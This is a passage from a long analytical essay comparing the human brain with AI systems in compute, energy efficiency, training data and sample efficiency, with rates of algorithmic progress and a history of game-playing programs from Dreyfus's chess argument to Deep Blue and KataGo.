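1. Carlsmith allowed for up to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Byrnes thinks 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ is more realistic, because the brain probably has nearer 10¹⁴ synapses than 10¹⁵.
2. Each signal takes about 1 FLOP to reproduce, since much of what a neuron does with its inputs may amount to simple logic.
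3. A program that used the brain's methods would not have to imitate neurons, which might save another factor of 100.
4. He therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very cautious upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip, performs 8.3 × 10¹³.

He doesn't derive the factor of 100, but he illustrates the idea with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that copied the console's behaviour exactly struggled to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is 1,000 times as fast. In the 1990s, less exact copies ran the same games on 25-megahertz computers.

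Training is harder to fit on one chip than running. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, but an RTX 4090 at full speed would still need 24 years to do it. If the saving in step 3 is real, the time falls to about three months. So unless the developer is willing to wait decades, the claim that one gaming chip is enough for training depends heavily on step 3, the least certain step.

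Memory is a further obstacle. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses holds one byte, the brain stores 100 terabytes, which the RTX 4090 would take 100 seconds to read once. But *Thoughts on hardware* argues that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the chip could read 100 times a second. Byrnes later raised the figure to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The higher figure exceeds the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed, but he still stands by his conclusion. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on LessWrong about the brain's efficiency, thinks training would take about 1,000 chips, because of memory rather than arithmetic.

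A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware* accepts the count of 10¹⁴ signals per second but objects that the signals are very sparse. Most synapses are silent at any moment, while graphics chips work best when processing whole blocks of numbers together. A brain and a chip that do the same total amount of arithmetic may therefore not perform equally well.

### Saving data often costs computation

Byrnes expects a future method to save both data and computation. The 2026 LessWrong essay that attributes most of the data gap to unfair comparisons argues that developers usually have to use more of one to save the other.

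One of its examples is Dreamer 4, a program that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. It built a simulation of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play and practised there. It did much better than earlier programs that had learned from 100 times as much data, but every hour of simulated play took computation. Another method finds pairs of related documents and trains a model to write one from the other. The model then generates new training documents. This gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given, but it required training the extra model and running it over the whole collection.

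The trade is not universal. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on moving grid patterns produced by simple random rules before training it on any text. It then learned from text about 1.5 times as fast, apparently because it had learned to infer hidden rules from the patterns. But according to the essay, such easy gains will probably run out, and training a human-level AI would probably take at least 1,000 times the computation of the best consumer chip.

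That is a reasonable forecast for methods related to today's, but a weaker one for the unfamiliar method that Byrnes expects. The brain shows that an efficient learner can exist, but it doesn't show how long people will take to invent one. The brain's design took a vast number of lifetimes to evolve, and a method short enough to fit in the genome could still be very hard to find.

### Gwern's proposal for a huge network and a small library

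In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) proposes a way for models to learn from less data. The idea is that present models learn too many facts and shortcuts, which reduce error on the training text but keep the models from finding the simpler rule that would also work on unfamiliar problems.

The proposal builds on an effect called grokking. In the original experiment, a small network memorised the answers to simple arithmetic problems. It solved all the problems it was trained on but got nearly all new ones wrong. When training continued for long enough, the network sometimes began to solve new problems too, because it had replaced the memorised answers with a general method.

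Grokking is far too slow to use directly on a large language model. Gwern suggests speeding it up with three changes:

1. Make the network enormous, with perhaps 100 trillion parameters, so that training has many possible paths from a memorised solution to a general one.
2. Train it on a small, varied collection of text, about the 100 million words used in the BabyLM contest, with the repetition filtered out.
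3. Repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Large adjustments would "catapult" the network out of a solution based on memory, and small ones would refine the next solution it found.

The hypothesis would explain why people have so many synapses, remember so little of what they read and still generalise well. It also predicts that a network trained this way will look unimpressive for a long time, forget many facts, and eventually become much harder to fool with tiny changes to an image. Developers could test it cheaply on arithmetic by keeping only the hardest 0.1% of problems and checking whether performance improves faster with scale under the new training.

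One pass through 100 million words would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. This is close to the estimate for 20 years of a brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and even 100 passes would take less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Storing the network would be the bigger problem. At two bytes per parameter, it would occupy 200 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 180 of the eight-chip servers that developers often use to run leading models. The proposal is therefore a way to learn from less data, but it would not make training possible on one gaming chip. Gwern expects that developers could shrink the network after training.

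The main evidence against this hypothesis is the Chinchilla law, under which even an infinitely large model would learn very little from such a small library. Gwern replies that the law describes ordinary training and would not apply to such a different method. Nobody has tested the idea at close to full size, and Gwern rates it "unlikely".

### How close the brain is to the Landauer limit

A separate dispute is about how much more energy-efficient physics allows computation to become. It concerns Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit, *kT* ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The minimum exists because resetting a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 turns two possible states into one, which lowers the cell's entropy by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the reset must release enough heat to raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much.

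At the Landauer limit, the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, so how far the brain is from this limit depends on how many bits it must erase to do its work. Sandberg's estimate of 11 orders of magnitude assumes that one bit is erased each time a neuron fires.

Cannell argues that the brain is within roughly one order of magnitude of what is physically possible for a device of its size and design. He first argues that a bit using only the Landauer minimum energy is useless, because it is wrong half the time or takes forever to change. The chance of an error falls as *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy used for the bit. At body temperature, using one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), or about 50 times the Landauer minimum, reduces that chance to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

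He then counts the brain's wiring as a chain of tiny devices, each a nanometre long and each spending about 10⁻¹⁹ joules to pass on a bit:

*10¹⁸ nanometres of wiring × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt*

For synapses, he treats each signal as a multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision. Because individual charged particles behave randomly, a device needs about 2¹⁶, or 65,000, of them to be that precise. Each signal therefore takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals per second need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain actually uses 10 to 20 watts, which is not far above the total.

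The calculation for wiring is open to objection because Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, not for moving one. As *Thoughts on hardware* points out, a nerve fibre carrying a signal uses energy along its whole length without doing any irreversible computation. Everyday cables also use less energy than Cannell's supposed minimum. A 100-metre network cable carries 10 billion bits per second in each direction with 2 to 5 watts at each end, which is 2 × 10⁻²¹ to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 20 to 50 times less than his figure. His figure is therefore not a law of physics, though it may be a fair estimate of the energy small wires use in practice, since it matches the tiny wires inside chips.

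The result for synapses depends on how precise they need to be. The number of particles needed quadruples with each extra bit, so a synapse with 5 bits of precision, which is close to some measurements, needs 1/64 as much energy as one with 8. Cannell replies that the most precise synapses dominate the total. Gwern also cites a 2022 study in which bird neurons used a third as much glucose as mammalian ones. If bird neurons do comparable work, human neurons are not at the limit of efficiency even for living tissue.

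Sandberg and Cannell mostly disagree about what to count. Sandberg counts only erased bits, while Cannell assumes that a machine needs something like the brain's wiring and precision. Neither gives the minimum energy for intelligence, because nobody knows which of the brain's computations are necessary for intelligence.

### What the physical limit would restrict

If Cannell is right, ordinary chips could approach the brain's energy efficiency but never greatly exceed it. He estimates that if researchers knew the brain's methods, 2021 chips could run human-level AIs on about 1 kilowatt each, 100 times the 10 watts he assumes a brain uses. On his account, better hardware could close most of that gap but add little beyond it. He infers that AI would improve more slowly after matching the brain, because most of the easy hardware gains would already be gone.

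An AI can still use more power than a brain does. By Cannell's own figures, an artificial brain as efficient as a real one could run 1,000 times faster on about 10 kilowatts. It would give off about as much heat per square centimetre as a current graphics chip, which engineers know how to cool. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $1 an hour, and in that hour it would do 1,000 hours of human-speed thinking.

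Software could improve as well. John von Neumann's brain presumably used about as much power as anyone else's, so the same 20 watts can support very different levels of ability. A machine could also use methods that brains can't. Neurons are so slow that the brain can complete only a few dozen sequential steps in the fraction of a second it takes to recognise a face. A chip can complete millions in that time, and some problems take much less total work when the steps can be done in sequence.

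A minimum energy per operation limits how many AIs a given power supply can run at once. But even if no machine could ever be more efficient than the brain, a one-gigawatt power station could support as much computation as 50 million brains. To prove that the Landauer limit prevents AI from doing a particular task, someone would have to show that this much computation is not enough for it, however well a developer organises the computation.

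## How fast AI systems have become more efficient

Developers have cut the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance much faster than they have cut the data. One reason is that they often train small models on extra text to save computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimate the extra text at up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount. Training this way lowers the energy per answer but widens the gap with brains in data use, so progress in computation, chips and data has to be considered separately.

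### Computation for the same result

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by dividing the FLOP an old method needs for a given result by the FLOP a new method needs. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, using AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the baseline. AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label for 79.1% of the images in a standard test. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks only until they matched that score, and counted the FLOP. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation needed had halved every 16 months. The 2019 network made 22 times fewer passes over the images, and each pass took half the computation.

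The measured gain depends partly on when AlexNet's developers stopped training. The network had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Either figure is well above the 11-fold hardware improvement over the same years that Hernandez and Brown attribute to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

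In 2024, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues made a similar estimate for language models by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of published systems. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small networks with and without each major innovation and found that together these saved less than a factor of ten. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of ten, leaving most of the gain unexplained. The gains they measured also overlapped, so a network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

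Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Transformers, which relate all the tokens in a passage to one another directly, then replaced them. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023:

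*352 (transformers) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (other changes) ≈ 3,400*

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, the gain over a decade could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain the paper attributes to Moore's law.

Algorithmic progress may therefore not bring today's abilities to small machines, since a method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of 352 in a huge run may save very little in a small one. But the evidence is thin. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figure lies five orders of magnitude beyond them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because those were the runs they were building. If computation stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small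 runs, as university groups already do to some extent. The historical record can't settle this, because nearly all of it comes from years when training runs were growing quickly.

Gundlach and colleagues add that a yearly rate means little without a stated baseline. They consider a series of increasingly large transformers that activate only part of the network for each token. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but 0% when compared with ordinary transformers, because every model in the series is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

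### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Most recent estimates are faster than a halving every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year. Anson Ho collects them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability to compare old and new models that had never taken the same test. Its main estimate was sixfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold across model families.

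Aaron Scher used a simpler method in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He took several levels of ability and measured how quickly the computation needed to reach each one fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2-fold and 200-fold. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both took an unusual amount of computation for their ability, so any ordinary model that later matched them looked like a large advance in efficiency.

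Ho's own best guess was that efficiency improved tenfold a year, including gains from later stages of training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. He found it hard to believe that new algorithms alone could explain this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year implies about a million-fold gain, but their designs are not that different. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text generated by other models.

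Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one called the teacher, shows how data can produce such a gain. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% of the computation to train, not counting the computation used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability, but a developer who wants to go beyond the best existing model has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

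Other evidence suggests that efficiency gains have done more to spread abilities than to extend them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Methods shared across the industry reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. The smallest training run that a major developer needed to reach a low score on a test of general knowledge shrank 50-fold. But the computation used to train the best-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold, and computation explains 80% to 90% of the top models' performance.

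The balance may have changed since their data ended. Ho observes that AI abilities improved over the following year without much growth in training computation, and he thinks improved data explains this better than larger training runs do.

Running a trained model has become cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition between sellers and for cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to algorithms. That rate is close to some estimates for training, but Byrnes warns in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* against treating the agreement as confirmation. The figures for training and running measure different things, and he attributes most of the efficiency gain in running models to distillation. Google's 33-fold fall in energy per prompt differs from both measures,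 because the prompts and the models both changed.

Published rates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and this disagreement matters beyond energy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the model's answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

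### Operations per joule

Koomey's law, the best-known trend in computing efficiency, is the observation that computations per joule double about every 18 months. Supercomputers have improved more slowly. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the most efficient machine in a twice-yearly ranking performed 4.5 billion FLOP per joule in late 2013 and 65 billion in 2023. That is a 15-fold gain in about a decade, compared with the at least 80-fold gain expected under Koomey's law.

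Chips for AI have improved faster, partly because designers have specialised them for the arithmetic that neural networks use. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) compares Nvidia's data-centre chips at the same 16-bit precision:

| Chip | Year | Joules per trillion FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14.14 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 |

The paper's fitted trend is a fall of 31% a year, or a halving in a little under two years. But efficiency improved 11-fold in the first four years and only threefold in the next four, which supports Dettmers's view that the easy improvements are running out.

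At the lowest precision each chip supports, energy per operation instead falls 42% a year. Over eight years, the two rates compound to about 20-fold and 80-fold reductions, so lower precision accounts for roughly a factor of four. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so each operation is less precise. Whether the saving is real depends on whether the model performs just as well with the less precise numbers. Four-bit precision can be halved only twice more, to a single bit.

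Published figures also tend to describe chips' peak performance. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports consistent gains in performance per watt over five generations of Google's own AI chips, but these gains are based on peak speed and rated power, not on measurements of real work.

Estimates of how far chips remain behind the brain in energy efficiency depend on how much computation the brain is assumed to perform. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) assumes 10¹⁸ operations per second and concludes that the graphics chips of 2012 were six to seven orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the brain. On the same assumption, the B200 is about four orders of magnitude less efficient. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ is right, the brain performs 50 trillion FLOP per joule, about 22 times as many as the B200, which performs about 2.3 trillion.

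The US Department of Energy hopes for a return to the older pace. Its roadmap, described in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), aims for a 100-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of microelectronics in ten years, which would match Koomey's law. The target for the following decade is only another factor of ten.

### From 924 hours of Atari to two

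The longest record of progress in sample efficiency comes from Atari games. DQN practiced each game for 924 hours, or 200 million frames, compared with two hours for a person. Its successors did not at first seem to narrow that gap. Lake and colleagues report that one later version reached 46% of the professional's score on Frostbite after 231 hours of practice and 19% after 116 hours. After two hours, it scored below 3.5%, hardly better than the 1.5% that random key presses achieve.

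For several years, the most ambitious projects simply used more data. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, found that the largest number of frames used per game rose 450-fold after DQN, to 90 billion, or about 48 years of play. Fast simulators made this practical. MuZero processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours, while DQN took nine and a half days to process 200 million. Roughly half of the improvement in the best scores came from the extra data.

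The algorithms also came to need less data. Dorner used the training curves in published papers to record how many frames each program needed to reach a fixed score. The lowest number halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score chosen. Progress sometimes paused. Almost nothing improved in 2016, until a new family of methods appeared the following year.

Researchers then began testing how well programs learn from limited practice. The Atari 100k test gives a program 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 games. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human tester, though scores can go higher.

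| Program | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 924 hours | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2 hours | 2.43 | 1.29 |

According to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), EfficientZero was the first program to beat the human tester on both averages after two hours of play. It roughly matched DQN using 1/500 of the data. That reduction is about nine halvings, and the two programs came out 81 months apart, so the data needed for this level of play halved about every nine months.

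EfficientZero V2 still lost to the tester on 11 of the 26 games. The averages obscure this because a few very high scores raise the mean, and a median above 1 doesn't show how the program did on its worst games.

EfficientZero V2 saves data mainly by planning with its world model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe how it works:

1. One network compresses the screen image into a short list of numbers, the state.
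2. A second network takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the points earned. This is the world model.
3. Before each move, the program tries out several actions inside the world model. It drops the weaker ones and spends its remaining simulations on the most promising.
4. It plays the winner. It then trains its networks to reach the same conclusion without the search, so that the next search starts from a better guess.
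5. It returns to earlier experience and evaluates it again with its improved model, so old moves keep providing new lessons.

DQN also reused old frames, but it could learn the value of an action only from what had happened after someone took it.

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft program, relies on a world model even more heavily, because it did all its practice inside the model. When the researchers gave the model all 2,500 hours of video but the matching key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours, it still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. This is encouraging for fields such as robotics, where video is plentiful but records of the movements behind it are scarce. But the people in the videos already knew how to play, so the program did not have to discover for itself that diamonds were worth digging for.

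### Language models on a fixed library

Until recently, few researchers tried to make language models learn as much as possible from a limited amount of text, because new text was easy to get. One experiment in 2025 limited training to 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate of the language a person takes in by adulthood. With standard methods, making the model larger or repeating the text more often eventually caused it to overfit, meaning that it memorised its training text and predicted new text less well.

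Two changes helped. The researchers used much stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits the details of its training data. When they adjusted the amount to suit each model's size, larger models kept getting better. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which tends to cancel out individual mistakes. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined, even with unlimited computation.

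An open contest called NanoGPT Slowrun took the idea further. Entrants try to predict text as well as possible after training on 100 million tokens, whereas the "speedruns" that inspired the name reward fast training on unlimited text. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. This tenfold saving in training data took a few weeks to find.

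The saving in data cost a great deal of computation. A model with Chinchilla's proportions, 20 tokens per parameter, would have 50 million parameters if it learned from a billion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

*standard model: 6 × 50 million × 1 billion = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP*

*Slowrun models, one pass: 6 × 18 billion × 100 million ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP*

A single pass through the text therefore takes 36 times the computation, and a method designed to learn as much as possible from a small amount of text is likely to make many passes. Q Labs considers this a good tradeoff because the supply of computing power grows much faster than the supply of text.

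Training on artificial data can also reduce the amount of ordinary text a model needs. Rewriting related documents produced 60% of the improvement that came from using 20 times as much text. If performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, that is equivalent to having about six times as much (20^0.6). In the experiment with moving grid patterns, which come from simple programs called cellular automata, 160 million tokens of patterns prepared a model for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text did. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate tokens to one another, so the patterns had probably taught the network how to look for connections.

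Nobody has shown that all these savings multiply when combined. Regularisation, averaging and artificial text may all reduce the same overfitting, so the total saving could be much smaller than their product.

### Has training sample efficiency barely moved?

Three months after Patel questioned whether training sample efficiency had improved much in recent years, Patel and Han tested a related question. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the models' scores on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

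Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe alone cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, well below the factor of 44 that would result if the two gains multiplied.

These savings in computation can be roughly converted into savings in data. In compute-optimal training, model size and the amount of text grow about equally, so computation grows with the square of the text. A recipe that needs 3.7 times less computation therefore needs about 1.9 times fewer tokens (√3.7). Halving the data in six years is very little progress on a gap of five orders of magnitude.

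By the same reasoning, the better text reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of about √12, or 3.5. This counts as sample efficiency only if the term includes improvements to the data as well as to the learner. A student who learns faster from a better textbook has not become a better learner. Patel is asking about the learner, and in that sense the experiment supports him.

It supports him only for small models, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of the most valuable changes appear at large scale, and Patel and Han say their runs were too small to reveal many such gains. They also think the main achievement of model research in those years was preventing the failures that stop large networks from learning, which made enormous training runs possible. Their experiment would not measure that achievement. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, which they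 say produced many of the gains of the previous two years.

Ho mentions a contrary result, in which he and his colleagues calculated that most of the progress in language models came from needing less data rather than fewer parameters. He calls this very weak evidence because small changes to the calculation could reverse the answer.

Patel's claim is therefore probably right about how developers have trained their leading models, but it is a poor guide to how hard improvement would be. On Atari, where researchers deliberately restricted the data, they cut the amount needed 500-fold in under seven years. In the Slowrun contest, participants found a tenfold saving within weeks. A tenfold saving would still only reduce a 200,000-fold gap to 20,000-fold.

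### How long the gaps would take to close

If a gap shrinks by the same factor every year, the time to close it is:

*years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly gain)*

The table applies this to three of the measured gaps. The hardware rows start from the B200 in 2024 and assume that the brain performs either 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The training rows start from Grok 4 in 2025 and compare it with 20 years of a brain's energy use. Their yearly rate of improvement is a rate of algorithmic progress multiplied by a 1.45-fold gain in hardware. The last row compares 40 trillion tokens with 200 million, and uses the rate for Atari games because nobody has measured a long-run rate for language models.

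| Gap | Size | Yearly gain | Years to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 22 | 1.45 (trend since 2016) | 8 |
| Hardware, brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 22 | 1.31 (trend since 2020) | 12 |
| Hardware, brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 2,200 | 1.45 | 21 |
| Training energy | 90,000 | 1.57 × 1.45 | 14 |
| Training energy | 90,000 | 3 × 1.45 | 8 |
| Training energy | 90,000 | 10 × 1.45 | 4 |
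| Training text | 200,000 | 2.5 (Atari rate) | 13 |

The training rows estimate when someone could reproduce Grok 4's abilities with the energy a person's brain uses while they grow up. They don't predict that the largest training runs will use that little energy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. With hardware efficiency improving 1.45-fold a year, their energy use would have risen more than threefold a year, widening the gap with a human upbringing even as methods improved.

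The eight-year estimate also assumes that algorithmic gains stay as large when training runs get smaller. Threefold gains each year for eight years would reduce Grok 4's training compute from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 10²³. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest savings depend on scale, progress would slow as the runs shrank.

The figure for text is the least certain. Atari programs could replace real play with simulated play because each game is small and has fixed rules, which a network can learn to predict from two hours of real play. Nobody has built a comparable simulation of everything people write about, so we have no good reason to expect language models to improve at the same rate.

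## Inefficient programs that beat people at games

Developers took years to build Atari programs that learned as quickly as people, but programs for other games beat the best human players while using far more computation or practice than people do. Games are the clearest historical test of whether inefficiency implies a limit, because every match has a definite result and developers often publish how much a program practiced.

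### What Dreyfus claimed about chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a famous early argument of this kind in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He argued that chess players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, often without knowing what drew their attention there, and then "count out" particular moves and replies, while computers could only count out. In his example, a player notices that an opponent's rook is undefended and only then works out how to attack it. He quoted an estimate by the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon that people consider far fewer than 100 positions before a move.

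Dreyfus did not say that machines would fail simply because they examined more positions. He made a missing-mechanism argument:

1. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with each move ahead, so a computer cannot examine them all.
2. A chess program therefore needs rules of thumb for which moves to ignore. All the rules then in use either discarded some good moves or risked leaving too many to examine.
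3. Better rules would need fuller definitions of terms such as "danger". But whether one piece is in danger can depend on whether others are, so a full definition would be circular.
4. People avoid the circle by leaving such terms partly vague. Digital computers cannot, so the limits of these programs eventually become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

Dreyfus put chess and Go in a class of activities that computers could handle only to a small extent. He thought that significant progress there would need an entirely different kind of computer, and that "the boundary is near". He conceded that a person who zeroed in and left the counting to a machine would be a formidable player. In his 1972 book, he again stressed zeroing in, and argued that computers are also limited because they have no bodies.

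By then a chess program called Mac Hack had beaten Dreyfus himself, as Dr. Dobb's recounts.

### Deep Blue's 36 billion positions per move

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move, according to the Washington Examiner. If a person examines fewer than 100 in that time, Deep Blue examined more than 360 million times as many.

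The result surprised experts, most of whom had expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits telling a class the year before that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Nerves may have affected the score, since Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that his team later found was a draw. But chess programs have since improved so much that no person can compete with them.

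Dreyfus was right that the computation needed for search grows exponentially with depth. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, Simon and Seirawan (1997) estimate that each extra ply (one move by one side) multiplied the positions Deep Blue had to examine by four or five. Doubling its speed between the 1996 and 1997 matches therefore let it look less than half a ply further ahead, and Simon and Seirawan credit most of its improvement to better chess knowledge. Exponential growth limited what Deep Blue could do by searching, but the limit was above the world champion's level, which no one could have worked out from the growth rate alone.

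### Was chess ever the target?

The day after the match, Dreyfus said on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that he had never claimed computers couldn't play chess. He said his 1965 remark that no program could play even amateur chess only described the programs of the time. He argued that chess is a formal game, isolated from the rest of human life, so Deep Blue's win had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in the everyday world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, also a guest, accused him of moving the goalposts.

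The 1965 paper partly supports Dreyfus. In it he mainly attacks the belief that every kind of thinking can be programmed, and he says that chess is in principle like the simpler games that computers can calculate. But he also says that programs which borrow human methods for complex formal problems, such as judging how good a chess position is, are "doomed to failure". Deep Blue combined that kind of judgement with search. In his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert also took Dreyfus to be explaining why machines could play checkers but not chess.

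Even if Dreyfus's real target was general intelligence, chess was one of his main examples of a task that needs zeroing in. Once a machine could win by counting out moves, the fact that people play differently was no longer evidence of a limit on machines. His claim about everyday life could still be true, but it needed other support.

Dennett also rejected the contrast between human and computer players. In a 2007 passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue*, he described Kasparov's brain as a "massively parallel search engine" that is very good at ignoring unpromising moves. If he is right, people also search through moves, but waste much less effort. Nobody knows enough about how the brain plays chess to tell whether he is.

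### Programs that learned to zero in

Later programs learned to pick out promising moves while running on ordinary digital computers. The leading open Go program, KataGo, has a neural network that gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then explores the most likely moves. The program practises against itself and, like EfficientZero V2, trains its network to match the search's results without searching.

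Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo's network can compete with top professionals without any search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 "visits" (roughly, positions examined) per move. That is within the range Newell, Shaw and Simon gave for human chess players. The program could now play well while examining about as few positions as a person does, but only after a great deal of practice.

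In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. A professional who played five games a day for 30 years would play about 55,000, so the two versions played about 90 and 530 times as many.

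These ratios are small compared with those for language, but they count only complete games. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, so at about 200 moves a game, its 4.9 million games took around 1.6 trillion simulations. A person who considered one position a second for eight hours a day would cover about 300 million in 30 years, so by this count the ratio is about 5,000.

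The energy gap in Go soon became much smaller. The first version of KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. KataGo trained on 4.2 million games, using the equivalent of 513 days on one V100 chip. At the V100's maximum power of 300 watts, that training would use 3.7 megawatt-hours, while a brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. Cooling and other hardware would raise KataGo's total somewhat. So a program could learn Go with about as much energy as a person's brain uses, while still needing far more games.

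### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

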